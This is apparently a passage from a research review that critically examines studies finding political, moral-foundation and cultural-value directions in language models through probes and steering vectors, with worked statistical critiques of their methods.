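A dominant left–right axis in a model may reflect the people in the data more than how the model organises politics. Kim and colleagues cite research on partisan sorting, in which Americans' party loyalties and views on separate issues have become more closely aligned. Votes in Congress exaggerate this alignment. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites work by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks showing that when parties are strongly polarised, one dimension fits the votes well even if legislators differ on several underlying issues.

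Ordinary people's views fit a single left–right axis less closely. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), survey respondents' liberal or conservative positions on different issues were all positively correlated, but views on labour unions and the death penalty fit the main axis poorly. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) scored the political views people expressed in three collections of chatbot conversations and found correlations of only 0.21, 0.27 and 0.36 between economic and social positions.

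If economic and social positions have equal variance and a correlation of r, the best single axis captures (1 + r)/2 of their total variance. That would be 95% if r were 0.9 in Congress, but it is only about 60 to 68% in the chat data. A researcher who probed a model using only politicians would therefore find almost one dimension, even if the model represented both positions separately.

Suppose a probe measures only economic position. Its correlation with the average of economic and social position is √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the two positions. In this imaginary Congress that is about 0.97, so the probe would look like an excellent left–right probe. Among the chat users it would be about 0.8, and the probe's correlation with their social views would be only 0.21 to 0.36.

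Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a line may poorly describe politics in less polarised countries. They suggest describing a position there as a mixture of several extreme viewpoints. Mixtures of three such viewpoints fill a triangle, which takes two dimensions. Researchers could test the existing American probes on speakers who break the usual pattern, such as libertarians and France's National Front, which Hu and colleagues mention as a party often described as far right despite its left-leaning economic policies. If a probe puts both near the centre, it is averaging economic and social positions. If it puts them clearly on opposite sides, it is mainly measuring one or the other.

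## Directions for moral foundations

Political labels are usually a single left–right score, whereas Moral Foundations Theory starts with five or six separate categories. Researchers studying moral directions therefore have to consider from the start how many dimensions there are. Their work is also relevant to politics, because liberals and conservatives weight the foundations differently.

### Vectors from moral vignettes

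In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the foundations in seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and in the assistant version of each. The 14 models have 7 to 70 billion parameters.

They used one-sentence vignettes of misconduct, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play, which violates the care foundation. They had GPT-5-mini expand an established set to about 200 vignettes for each of five foundations, plus a sixth category, social norms, for behaviour that breaks a convention without being immoral. For each foundation and layer, they averaged the residual-stream activations at the last token and subtracted the average for the social norms vignettes. The subtraction keeps the resulting vector from also representing that the behaviour is odd.

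Yu and colleagues tested the vectors on text written by people by projecting Reddit posts onto them. They used posts that annotators had confidently assigned to a single foundation. In all seven base models, posts about a foundation scored higher than baseline posts without moral content, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The median over the models ranged from 0.24 for loyalty to 0.39 for authority, which corresponds to AUCs of 0.56 and 0.61. These separations are weak, although Yu and colleagues call the foundations highly separable. At 0.39 standard deviations, a classifier would sort about 58% of posts correctly, against 50% by guessing. The gap between the parties in Tam's tweet data was about five times as wide.

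Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model and foundation using the same posts. But the difference of means predicted party from Tam's tweets much less well than a trained probe did, so the models may contain more information about the foundations than these vectors capture.

The base models already separate the foundations to some extent, so pre-training alone must produce this structure. Post-training changed it differently in each family. Separation grew by 0.35 standard deviations for care in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but shrank by 0.09 to 0.34 for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers measured these changes at the base model's best layer, which favours finding a decline. But even at their own best layers, the Qwen2.5 assistants usually separated the foundations less well than their base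 models or about equally well.

Post-training also made the vectors more consistent across the layers of the Llama models. Posts about a foundation should score higher on its vector than baseline posts, but in base Llama 3.1 8B they scored lower in 33% of the combinations of layer and foundation. In the assistant version, this fell to 4%. In the 70B model, it fell from 25% to 3%.

For four of the models, Yu and colleagues also looked for the sparse autoencoder features closest in direction to each foundation's vector. GPT-5.1 described the texts that activate each feature, and five people familiar with the theory checked the descriptions. Some features match sensible parts of a foundation, such as physical suffering and emotional distress for care. Others have little to do with morality. In the Llama 3.1 8B assistant, one authority feature activates on job titles such as "assistant professor",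 and one fairness feature activates on discussions of the strength of evidence from medical studies. The vectors seem to capture both the moral concern and subjects that tend to appear alongside it.

### Steering answers to a moral questionnaire

Yu and colleagues then gave the models a moral foundations questionnaire while steering them. They added or subtracted each vector at the last token of the prompt, scaled to at most 20% of the length of a typical activation at that layer. The score for each item was the average of the ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the steered foundation rose in nearly a straight line as more of the vector was added.

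That count is weaker evidence than it seems. Over a small enough distance, a smooth function changes in nearly a straight line in any direction, so random vectors would often produce straight lines too, and about half of those would rise. The researchers searched every layer and passed a combination if any layer had a rising straight line. They report no control that puts random vectors through the same search, which would show how often a combination passes by chance. They also report only how each vector changed its own foundation's score, not how it affected the other four, so a vector that made the model rate every statement higher would have passed.

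The size of the effect varies a lot between models. The largest push raised the score on the five-point scale by about 0.28 points in the Llama 3.1 8B assistant, compared with 0.08 in the base model. In Mistral 7B, the increase was about 0.52 in the assistant and 0.03 in the base model. The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern, with base versions two to four times as responsive as the assistants.

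Steering with a combination of the ten closest sparse features had a larger effect than steering with the foundation vector in 17 of 20 comparisons. In the Llama 3.1 8B assistant, however, it also lowered accuracy more on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. At the strongest steering, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points with the features, compared with 0.6 points or less with the vector. The features' larger moral effect could be partly because they disrupt the model more.

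Steering with the foundation vectors lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models tested, within the main range of strengths. At twice the maximum strength, the worst loss was 5.2 points. The result for the Qwen3 30B assistant is uninformative because the model scored only 26% before any steering, and guessing among four options would give 25%. The scoring method evidently didn't suit this model, which was also the one involved in both failures among the 70 combinations. MMLU doesn't measure changes in refusals, bias or toxicity, which Yu and colleagues leave to later work.

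### Six probes with something in common

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied how the foundations' directions relate to one another in three small base models from the Allen Institute for AI: two versions of OLMo-2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE, which has 7 billion but uses only 1.3 billion for each token. The study includes liberty as a sixth foundation. For each foundation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched in length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a linear probe on 32 of each foundation's pairs to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, using activations averaged over the whole sentence.

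All six probes reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, although each test had only 16 sentences. In a middle layer of the 1B model, the cosines between the probes' directions averaged 0.26, and every pair was positive. Cosines close to 1 would mean that the model has a single detector of moral content, and cosines close to 0 would mean that the foundations have nothing in common. The average cosine was 0.013 between six probes built the same way for non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the foundations are distinct but share a component that the non-moral concepts lack.

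This component forms early in training. The average cosine rose from 0.06 in the untrained 1B model to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000.

The non-moral comparison is useful but not quite fair, because tense and sentiment are unrelated, whereas the moral foundations all concern morality. Probes for six different sports would probably share a component too. A cosine of 0.26 may only mean that the foundations are related subjects. Reblitz-Richardson raises another possibility, that the shared component is emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged. Emotional sentences without moral content would test this, but the study didn't include them.

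The study also found that the six directions span five effective dimensions at every layer. This result is not very informative, because the calculation first subtracts the average direction, which limits six directions to at most five dimensions, and because random directions and probes on the untrained model also reach five. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it shows only that the directions have not collapsed into one.

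The small training sets are a more serious problem. Each probe for the 1B model has 2,048 weights but was trained on only 64 sentences, so many different directions can separate the sentences perfectly, and which one the training finds depends partly on their accidental features. Reblitz-Richardson resampled the pairs 200 times and found that, from layer 6 onwards, the new directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original. But the resamples reuse the same sentences, so they don't measure how much the direction would change with new ones.

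A second experiment used 300 short dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller (care against authority). There were 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, and each pair got its own probe. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of the dilemma's direction w lies in the plane spanned by the directions of its two foundations:

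S = ‖projection of w onto the plane‖²

S is 1 if the direction of a dilemma's probe lies entirely in the plane spanned by the two foundations in conflict, and 0 if it is perpendicular to that plane. At each dilemma's best layer, S averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes spanned by foundations not involved in the dilemma and about 0.001 for random directions. The dilemma probes therefore reflect the particular foundations in conflict. The two foundations contribute about equally.

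The remaining 88% also contains the narrative style of the dilemmas and the noise from fitting each probe to 16 pairs, so it can't support Reblitz-Richardson's interpretation that the model represents the moral tension itself before resolving it. Comparing the dilemmas with stories about non-moral conflicts, such as choosing between two good job offers, would help to separate moral tension from style.

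### How the comparison text shapes the geometry

The cosines between foundation directions depend heavily on what the researcher subtracts. Suppose that m₁ to mₖ are the average activations for k foundations, and that each direction contrasts one foundation with the average of the others:

dᵢ = mᵢ − (sum of the other averages) / (k − 1)

Each average enters the sum of all the dᵢ once with weight 1 and k − 1 times with weight −1/(k − 1), so the vectors add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is then also zero. If every dᵢ has length L and the mean cosine over all pairs is c, this gives

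0 = kL² + k(k − 1)L²c, and therefore c = −1/(k − 1)

The mean cosine is −0.25 for five foundations and −0.20 for six, whatever the model has learned. A researcher who saw these negative values might wrongly conclude that the foundations oppose each other.

Subtracting neutral text has the opposite effect. If n is the average activation for one set of neutral sentences and m is the average over all the foundations, then

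mᵢ − n = (mᵢ − m) + (m − n)

The second term is the same for every foundation, so it makes their directions more similar. For example, the averages for three foundations could form an equilateral triangle, each one unit from the centre. Contrasting each foundation with the other two gives directions with pairwise cosines of −0.5. With the same averages, contrasting each foundation with neutral text one unit directly below the centre gives cosines of (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 1) = 0.25. If the neutral text is two units below, the cosines are (4 − 0.5)/(4 + 1) = 0.70.

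Reblitz-Richardson demonstrates the effect in the 1B model with six non-moral concepts. The table adds the calculated value for foundations contrasted with one another.

| Directions | Contrasted with | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | the other five foundations | −0.20 (calculated) |
| Six non-moral concepts | separate matched sentences for each | 0.013 |
| Six moral foundations | separate matched sentences for each | 0.26 |
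| Six non-moral concepts | one shared set of neutral sentences | 0.53 |

Unrelated concepts contrasted with a shared neutral set look twice as similar as the moral foundations do with separate sets. This undermines part of the study's replication on other material, in which Reblitz-Richardson contrasted 30 of the original human-written vignettes, five per foundation, with a shared neutral baseline in the 7B model. The mean cosine was again positive, at 0.42 to 0.62, but a shared baseline tends to produce positive cosines anyway.

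The same replication shows how much a direction depends on its dataset. The care direction from the vignettes and the one from the original sentences had a cosine of only 0.19. For the other foundations, the cosine ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Low values are expected because five vignettes give a noisy estimate. The informative comparison would be whether one dataset's care direction is closer to the other's care direction than to the other's loyalty direction, but Reblitz-Richardson reports cosines only for matching foundations.

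The contrast between 0.26 and 0.013 holds despite this problem, because both sets of probes used separate matched sentences. Direct comparisons between two foundations also hold, since n cancels out of the difference between mᵢ − n and mⱼ − n. The perfect accuracies don't show how well the model distinguishes foundations such as care and loyalty from each other, because each probe learned only to tell its foundation from neutral text. Training a classifier on pairs of foundations would be a simple way to measure this.

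### Whether the foundations form the expected groups

Neither study found the theory's individualizing group (care and fairness, plus liberty in Reblitz-Richardson's version) or its binding group in the models.

Reblitz-Richardson compared the average cosine within the groups with the average between them. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The estimates are more informative. In layer 7 of the 1B model, the average cosine was 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them, and the expected split ranked no higher than fourth of the ten at any layer. Noise could mask a small effect, but a strong division into these two groups is unlikely.

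Yu and colleagues used vignettes to compute a vector for each pair of foundations, then measured how well it separated the corresponding Reddit posts. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. Loyalty and authority were hardly separable in any model, with distances of 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations, while sanctity was clearly separate from the rest in 12. The foundations seem to form three groups: care, sanctity, and all the others. Some of the distances may be small because the vectors transfer poorly from vignettes to Reddit posts, rather than because the models merge the foundations.

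The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest. Reblitz-Richardson gives all the cosines for three layers of the 1B model. In each of these layers, fairness is closer to authority than to care, and loyalty and authority are one of the three closest pairs. The studies disagree about sanctity, which Reblitz-Richardson found clustered with care at 10 of 16 layers. That pairing is fragile, since care is closer to some other foundation than to sanctity in all three layers with published cosines.

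Shared subject matter could explain much of this pattern. Sentences about fairness, loyalty and authority are often set in workplaces, teams and institutions with rules. Liberty and authority are opposing values, yet the cosine between their directions in layer 7 is 0.324, the second highest of the 15 pairs. This makes sense if both directions respond to text about people exercising power, whether the text favors liberty or authority.

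Psychologists also disagree about whether morality has several dimensions. According to the theory of dyadic morality, moral judgements are based on perceived harm. Yu and colleagues argue that separable directions support the view that there are several foundations, but a single scale of harm could also explain why the directions separate each foundation from social norms. If the vignettes for every foundation describe more harmful acts than breaches of convention, all five vectors could point along that scale and each would still separate posts about its own foundation. A vector between two foundations could also work because the acts in one set are more harmful. Matching the vignettes on how harmful people judge them to be would remove this explanation.

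The dilemmas provide better evidence for several dimensions. They overlapped more than twice as much with the planes of their own foundations as with those of other foundations. The overlaps would be equal if all six foundation directions were noisy copies of one direction. The directions therefore contain something specific to each foundation, though it may only be the subject of the text.

### Moral topic and moral verdict

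Recognising that a text concerns loyalty is different from judging that someone acted well. A model could have separate directions for the two, and the methods described so far mostly find directions for the topic. Yu and colleagues' vignettes all describe misconduct, so their vectors don't contrast right with wrong. A text could score high for care because it describes cruelty, condemns it or defends it.

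Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, separated topic from verdict in 14 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases, one better than the other. Some pairs are moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involve norms that aren't moral, such as aesthetic norms (trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion) and norms of evidence (verifying a surprising statistic before citing it, or just trusting it). The rest describe things that are good or bad without involving anyone's conduct, such as a harvest. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They then added "is" or "is morally" to each phrase and compared the probability the models gave to next words like "good" and "acceptable" with that of words like "bad" and "wrong".

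Liga and colleagues found a verdict direction by subtracting the average activation for the worse versions from the average for the better ones. The directions from moral pairs and from pairs about non-moral norms were similar, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the non-moral direction made all 14 models more favourable towards everything, including moral acts and harvests.

Subtracting the average representation of phrases about other norms from that of moral phrases gave a topic direction. Adding this direction made every model more likely to call a matter moral, but it lowered the models' evaluations of all kinds of phrases, not just moral ones.

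The models can usually identify which norm applies. When completing "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard in 81 to 92% of cases. This information has only a small influence on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or altering the direction for moral words reduced the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11%, and had less effect, or none, on the other pairs.

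In these results, the models distinguish many moral topics but seem to evaluate nearly everything on a single scale from good to bad. That scale also covers hedges and statistics, so it isn't specific to harm. The evidence is limited to short English phrases and the words that immediately follow them, and longer moral arguments may involve more than one scale.

The study also gives a reason to distrust features labelled "moral". Liga and colleagues selected sparse autoencoder features that distinguished moral from neutral prompts, and found that most of them responded to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. These features were 70 to 99% as active for phrases on non-moral topics, such as harvests, followed by "is morally" as they were for moral phrases. They were far less active for moral phrases without that word.

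To show that a model has come to value loyalty more, and not just write about it more often, someone monitoring its values would need to contrast texts that endorse loyalty with texts on the same subject that reject it.

### Moral and political directions

Giving a model a moral outlook in the prompt can shift its political answers. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, gave 12 models answers to a moral questionnaire, told the models that these answers described their own moral outlook, and then had them take the Political Compass Test. The table shows the average change in the models' scores when the questionnaire answers endorsed a moral foundation instead of rejecting it. Each axis runs from −10 to 10, and negative scores are economically left or socially libertarian.

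| Foundation | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 |
| Sanctity | 0.61 | 4.83 |

The signs match the pattern in American surveys. The binding foundations mainly moved the social axis, whereas care and fairness moved the economic axis more, so a single left–right score would hide part of the effect. Some of the link may come from overlapping questions. For example, both questionnaires ask about children and obedience.

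*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) gave models such as GPT-3 political prompts and compared the models' scores on the moral foundations with those of liberal, moderate and conservative people. The largest GPT-3 model tested came closer to the human scores than the smaller ones did.

Both experiments could produce these results even if moral and political directions don't overlap. A model could use the correlation between valuing obedience and being conservative to predict how a person with those moral views would answer. In fact, the shift for authority on the social axis grew from 6.80 to 9.28 when Yuan and colleagues asked the models to act as a political strategist courting a voter with those views. By contrast, when Hollbeck and colleagues steered Mistral along a direction separating deontological from consequentialist reasoning, its political answers didn't change.

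Yu and colleagues come closest to testing the link between moral and political orientation inside a model. They steered all 14 models along the difference between care and authority, then asked each to rate its political views from very liberal to very conservative. Steering towards care should make the rating more liberal, but it did so in only four models. The rating became more conservative in six and didn't change measurably in the other four. The main text nevertheless presents the result as recovering the known link between binding values and conservatism. The researchers suggest that a single question is noisy and that post-training may suppress political self-descriptions. Suppression could explain the assistants whose ratings didn't change, but not the four base models whose ratings became more conservative. Where steering had the expected effect, the effect was tiny. In base Qwen2.5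 7B, the strongest steering changed the rating by about 0.14 on the seven-point scale.

The same push worked better on a questionnaire about personal values, where 76% of the changes had the expected sign. The models' answers shifted toward concern for others' welfare and away from tradition and conformity. But two of the six outcomes are summaries that include the other four, so the 76% is weaker evidence than it appears.

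*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) builds one steering vector for the individualizing foundations as a group and another for the binding ones. This kind of contrast would be natural to compare with a left–right direction, but the study derives each vector from a single pair of prompts, so each vector also contains every incidental difference between its two prompts.

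None of these studies reports the cosine between a moral and a political direction in the same model. It would be easy to measure, because Tam used the Llama 3.1 8B assistant and recorded the residual stream at the last token, as did Yu and colleagues. The political direction should be compared with differences between foundations, such as loyalty minus care, to cancel out the component shared by all moral text. A high cosine would still be ambiguous, since it might only reflect Republicans tweeting more often about the armed forces. Liberal and conservative arguments that appeal to the same foundation would be better material, such as arguments that loyalty to one's country means defending immigrants or supporting border controls. If the political direction separated these arguments while their scores on the loyalty direction were similar, the model would be distinguishing political position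 from moral concern.

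## Directions for cultural and personal values

Moral Foundations Theory predicts little about the angles between the directions for its foundations, beyond two loose groups. Two other schemes make more precise predictions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged personal values in a circle, and researchers use the World Values Survey to place countries on a map with two axes. If a model's directions closely followed either pattern, that match would be stronger evidence about how the model organises values than an accurate probe for any single value.

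### A circle and a map

Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition, benevolence, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Neighbouring values are compatible, so people who value achievement are more likely to value power too. Values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The values form four broad groups, with openness to change opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. A finer version used in language research has 20 values.

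If a model's value directions matched this circle exactly, they would all lie in one plane. With 20 evenly spaced values, neighbours would be 18 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.95. Values a quarter of the way round from each other would have a cosine of 0, and opposite values would have a cosine of −1. But the theory describes people's priorities, and a model could encode that two values conflict without giving them opposite directions. A weaker prediction is that values closer together on the circle have higher cosines.

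The World Values Survey has measured people's values in many countries since the 1980s. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the Inglehart–Welzel map combines ten of the survey's measures, including trust in others, national pride, the importance of God, and views on abortion and homosexuality, into two scores. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. A country's position on the map is the average of its respondents' scores. This scheme predicts two directions inside a model, one for each score. Any direction that represents a country can be tested by projecting it onto these two, which should recover the country's position on the map.

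### Steering towards Schwartz's values

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, looked for the ten values in Llama-2-7b-chat and eight other open models of up to 72 billion parameters. When they asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value of security, many of the positive texts were about digital or financial security, so a classifier could have learned those subjects instead of the value. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the characters acted on the opposite value in the same situation. The positive and negative texts then shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, up from 3.

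They trained a linear classifier on the activations at each layer and used its weights w as the value's direction. During generation, they add the smallest push that brings the classifier's probability for the value up to a threshold P₀. For an activation e and a classifier with intercept b, the length of that push is

ε = (logit(P₀) − w · e − b) / ‖w‖

where logit(P₀) is the logarithm of P₀/(1 − P₀). An activation already above the threshold gets no push.

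Three people judged that the steered Llama 2 prioritised the intended value in 79 to 87% of its answers, compared with 47 to 52% when a fixed difference-of-means vector was used instead and 30 to 43% when the model was asked to play someone with that value. Steering also reduced accuracy on four MMLU subjects from 47.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing. Adding a detector that switches steering off when a question doesn't concern values restored accuracy to 45.5%. The detector protects unrelated tasks, but this result doesn't show that the model can still reason well while it is being steered.

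*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) derives value directions from the models' own replies. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 26,334 real user queries, once without a system prompt and once with a system prompt to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. The difference in mean activations gave an unprompted and a prompted vector for each of the ten values.

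On Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale, steering with the unprompted vectors raised the target value's score by an average of 1.74 points across five languages, and steering with the prompted vectors raised it by 2.21. These figures may somewhat overstate the effect because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and strength. The vectors also changed behavior on a separate benchmark of text-based games, where the power vector increased power-seeking and the benevolence vector reduced it.

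For each value, Han and colleagues also took the prompted and unprompted vectors and removed from each its component along the other. The remainders of the prompted vectors still raised scores by 1.62 points, compared with 0.47 for those of the unprompted vectors. The differences between the prompted and unprompted vectors pointed in similar directions for all ten values, with a mean cosine of 0.476, so part of each prompted vector seems to represent following the system prompt. A vector built from role-play prompts may therefore combine a value with following the instruction to express it.

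A good control is to steer towards one value and measure the others, because *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found that when the prompt named one of Schwartz's values, unrelated values had more influence on the answers than the relevant one. The control matters even more for *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which steers towards a person's profile by adding the vectors for several values at once. If three of those vectors share a component, such as a tendency to give approving answers, that component is added three times.

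### Whether opposed values point in opposite directions

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested the circle directly. For each of 20 values, they sampled 200 questions, each with one answer that expresses the value and one that doesn't. They compared seven steering methods by how well the cosines between the resulting vectors matched the circle, and by how much more often the steered model chose the answer that expresses the value. The table gives the Spearman correlation with the circle and the gain in percentage points for two base models.

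| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: circle | Qwen3.5-9B: gain | Llama 3.1 8B: circle | Llama 3.1 8B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| Rotation towards the value | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| Learned path through activations | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| Three methods that optimise the output directly | 0.03 to 0.12 | 5.5 to 9.6 | −0.05 to 0.11 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
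| Averages of unsteered activations | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

In Qwen, vectors trained only to produce the right answer steer nearly as well as the others but show almost no trace of the circle. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence of how a model arranges its values. In Llama, vectors trained this way also steer much worse than those from the top three methods.

A correlation of 0.5 shows a real but loose resemblance. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, is too low because the test treats the 190 pairs of values as independent, though they come from only 20 vectors. Shuffling the names of the values and recalculating the correlation would be a fairer test. Values that are neighbours on the circle also tend to appear in the same arguments, which could make their vectors similar. The correlations fell when the researchers favoured examples labelled with a single value, but they remained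 significant for the methods that had matched the circle.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that opposed values have opposite directions, because Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before calculating the cosines. They had good reason to, since in most of their data people wrote the answer that supports a proposal and a language model wrote the one that criticises it, so every vector probably includes agreement and human style. But subtracting an average can make similar vectors look opposed, as with the moral foundations. If the vectors for security and self-direction were (3, 1) and (3, −1), their cosine would be 0.8, but subtracting their average would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are opposite. Steering with the original security vector would still push the model towards self-direction.

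Jin and colleagues compared their vectors without subtracting an average. In a middle layer of Llama 2, values in the same group had similar directions, but so did some opposed values, including security and self-direction. The training texts should have given these two different directions, since the negative examples for security showed people acting freely and unpredictably. The vectors may be similar because they share a component that represents approval. Liga and colleagues found one good–bad direction that applied to both moral acts and garden hedges, and texts that illustrate a value may describe more admirable behaviour than the negative examples do. Removing the good–bad direction from all ten vectors would test this explanation.

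The same problem affects the claim that steering towards one value suppresses its opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted each value's average effect before testing for this pattern, so an opposed value could count as suppressed when it had merely increased less than the others.

Han and colleagues also report a circular pattern in the component that the prompted and unprompted vectors share. Rotating and scaling the four broad groups to match the theory gave an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but four points are easy to fit. If the groups were placed at random in a plane and the fit could also mirror them, as standard software allows, R² would average about 0.5 and exceed 0.6 nearly a third of the time. The better-than-random match for all ten values is stronger evidence.

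### What a country direction contains

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) studied why models often give American answers to questions in other languages. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question mentioned Japan. To steer Gemma 2 9B, they subtracted its average activation for questions without a country from its average for the same questions with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They used five countries: the United States, France, Russia, Turkey and Bangladesh.

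They also calculated a vector from only the questions about which of two first names was more likely, and tested it on other subjects. The table shows the share of answers that fitted the local culture.

| Questions | Language as the only clue | With the vector from names | With the country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Cities | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Culture questions written by an OpenAI model | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
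| CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that the vector represents something more abstract than any one task. That fits the result for cities, but on CulturalBench the gain is less than two percentage points. Much of the vector isn't specific to a country. For questions about Turkey, the average of the other countries' vectors raised the share of local answers from 0.56 to 0.68, almost as much as Turkey's own vector (0.70). One of the two options was always American, so such a vector could work by making the model avoid that option. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers got a similar improvement when each option came from a different country. The vector might instead make the model choose the answer that matches the language of the question.

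None of these tests measures values. A model can learn that Mehmet is a Turkish name and İzmir a Turkish city without changing its answers about religion or obedience. One could test whether a country direction also encodes values by steering the model with the vector derived from names and asking it the ten map questions.

### Survey answers and stereotypes

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, did measure values. They turned the ten measures behind the map into 600 dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with days off that employees choose. They paired each dilemma with two opposite answers and, for each axis, subtracted the mean activation for one set of answers from the mean for the other. None of these texts mentioned a country. They then steered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters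 towards Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, and estimated the models' positions from their probabilities of answering A or B.

Steering moved the models in both directions, but the axes were hard to separate. For each unit of movement along the intended axis, the models moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. Dang and colleagues compare this with the correlation of 0.474 between the two scores across countries. If the axes have similar scales, that correlation would predict a spillover of about 0.47, so the axes are more closely linked in the models than in the survey. The questions may explain some of the link, because acceptance of homosexuality belongs to one axis and acceptance of abortion to the other. A single direction from restrictive to permissive views would move both.

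The models came closest to a country's survey position when the researchers combined steering with a detailed description of a person from that country. The improvement over the unsteered model was significant for every pairing of model and country except Gemma and Denmark. General knowledge declined somewhat, and Gemma's accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU fell from 60.8% to as low as 53.0%.

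These results don't show that the models encode what Danes or Vietnamese people value, because the researchers wrote the descriptions from each country's average answers to the same survey and chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to the country's position. A model can also match that position when errors in its answers offset each other, for instance if the answers show too much tolerance of homosexuality and too little trust in other people. The model's position on the map also depends on the assumption that probabilities in a dilemma can be converted directly into survey scores. In a check with 65 people in Vietnam, answers to the original questions significantly predicted choices in the dilemmas for only six of the ten measures.

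A stereotype would exaggerate a country's typical answers and leave out the disagreement within it. The distance between two averages can't detect that missing disagreement. For country prompts, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) instead compares models' answers to 101 survey questions with the distribution of answers in each of 13 countries. Researchers could make the same comparison for steering.

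The existing evidence on stereotypes comes from stories. Veselovsky and colleagues had Gemma write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts. Stating the country made the stories more alike, while steering kept them nearly as varied as when language was the only clue. In Turkish, the average similarity was 0.396 with language alone, 0.411 with steering and 0.434 with the country stated. A language model also rated the steered stories less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture than those with the country stated, but no readers from these countries checked its ratings. Stories can also vary a lot while relying on the same clichés. Steering may avoid some stereotyping, but nobody has yet shown that the same vector improves both stories and survey answers.

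### Predicting a model's own choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a direction that predicts what a model itself prefers. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and made them choose one. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

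P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 0.8 and both variances are 0.32, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better such utilities fitted its choices.

They then trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations for that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This method gets around the problem that a model's default lean hardly varies, because the outcomes vary and the model's own choices supply the labels.

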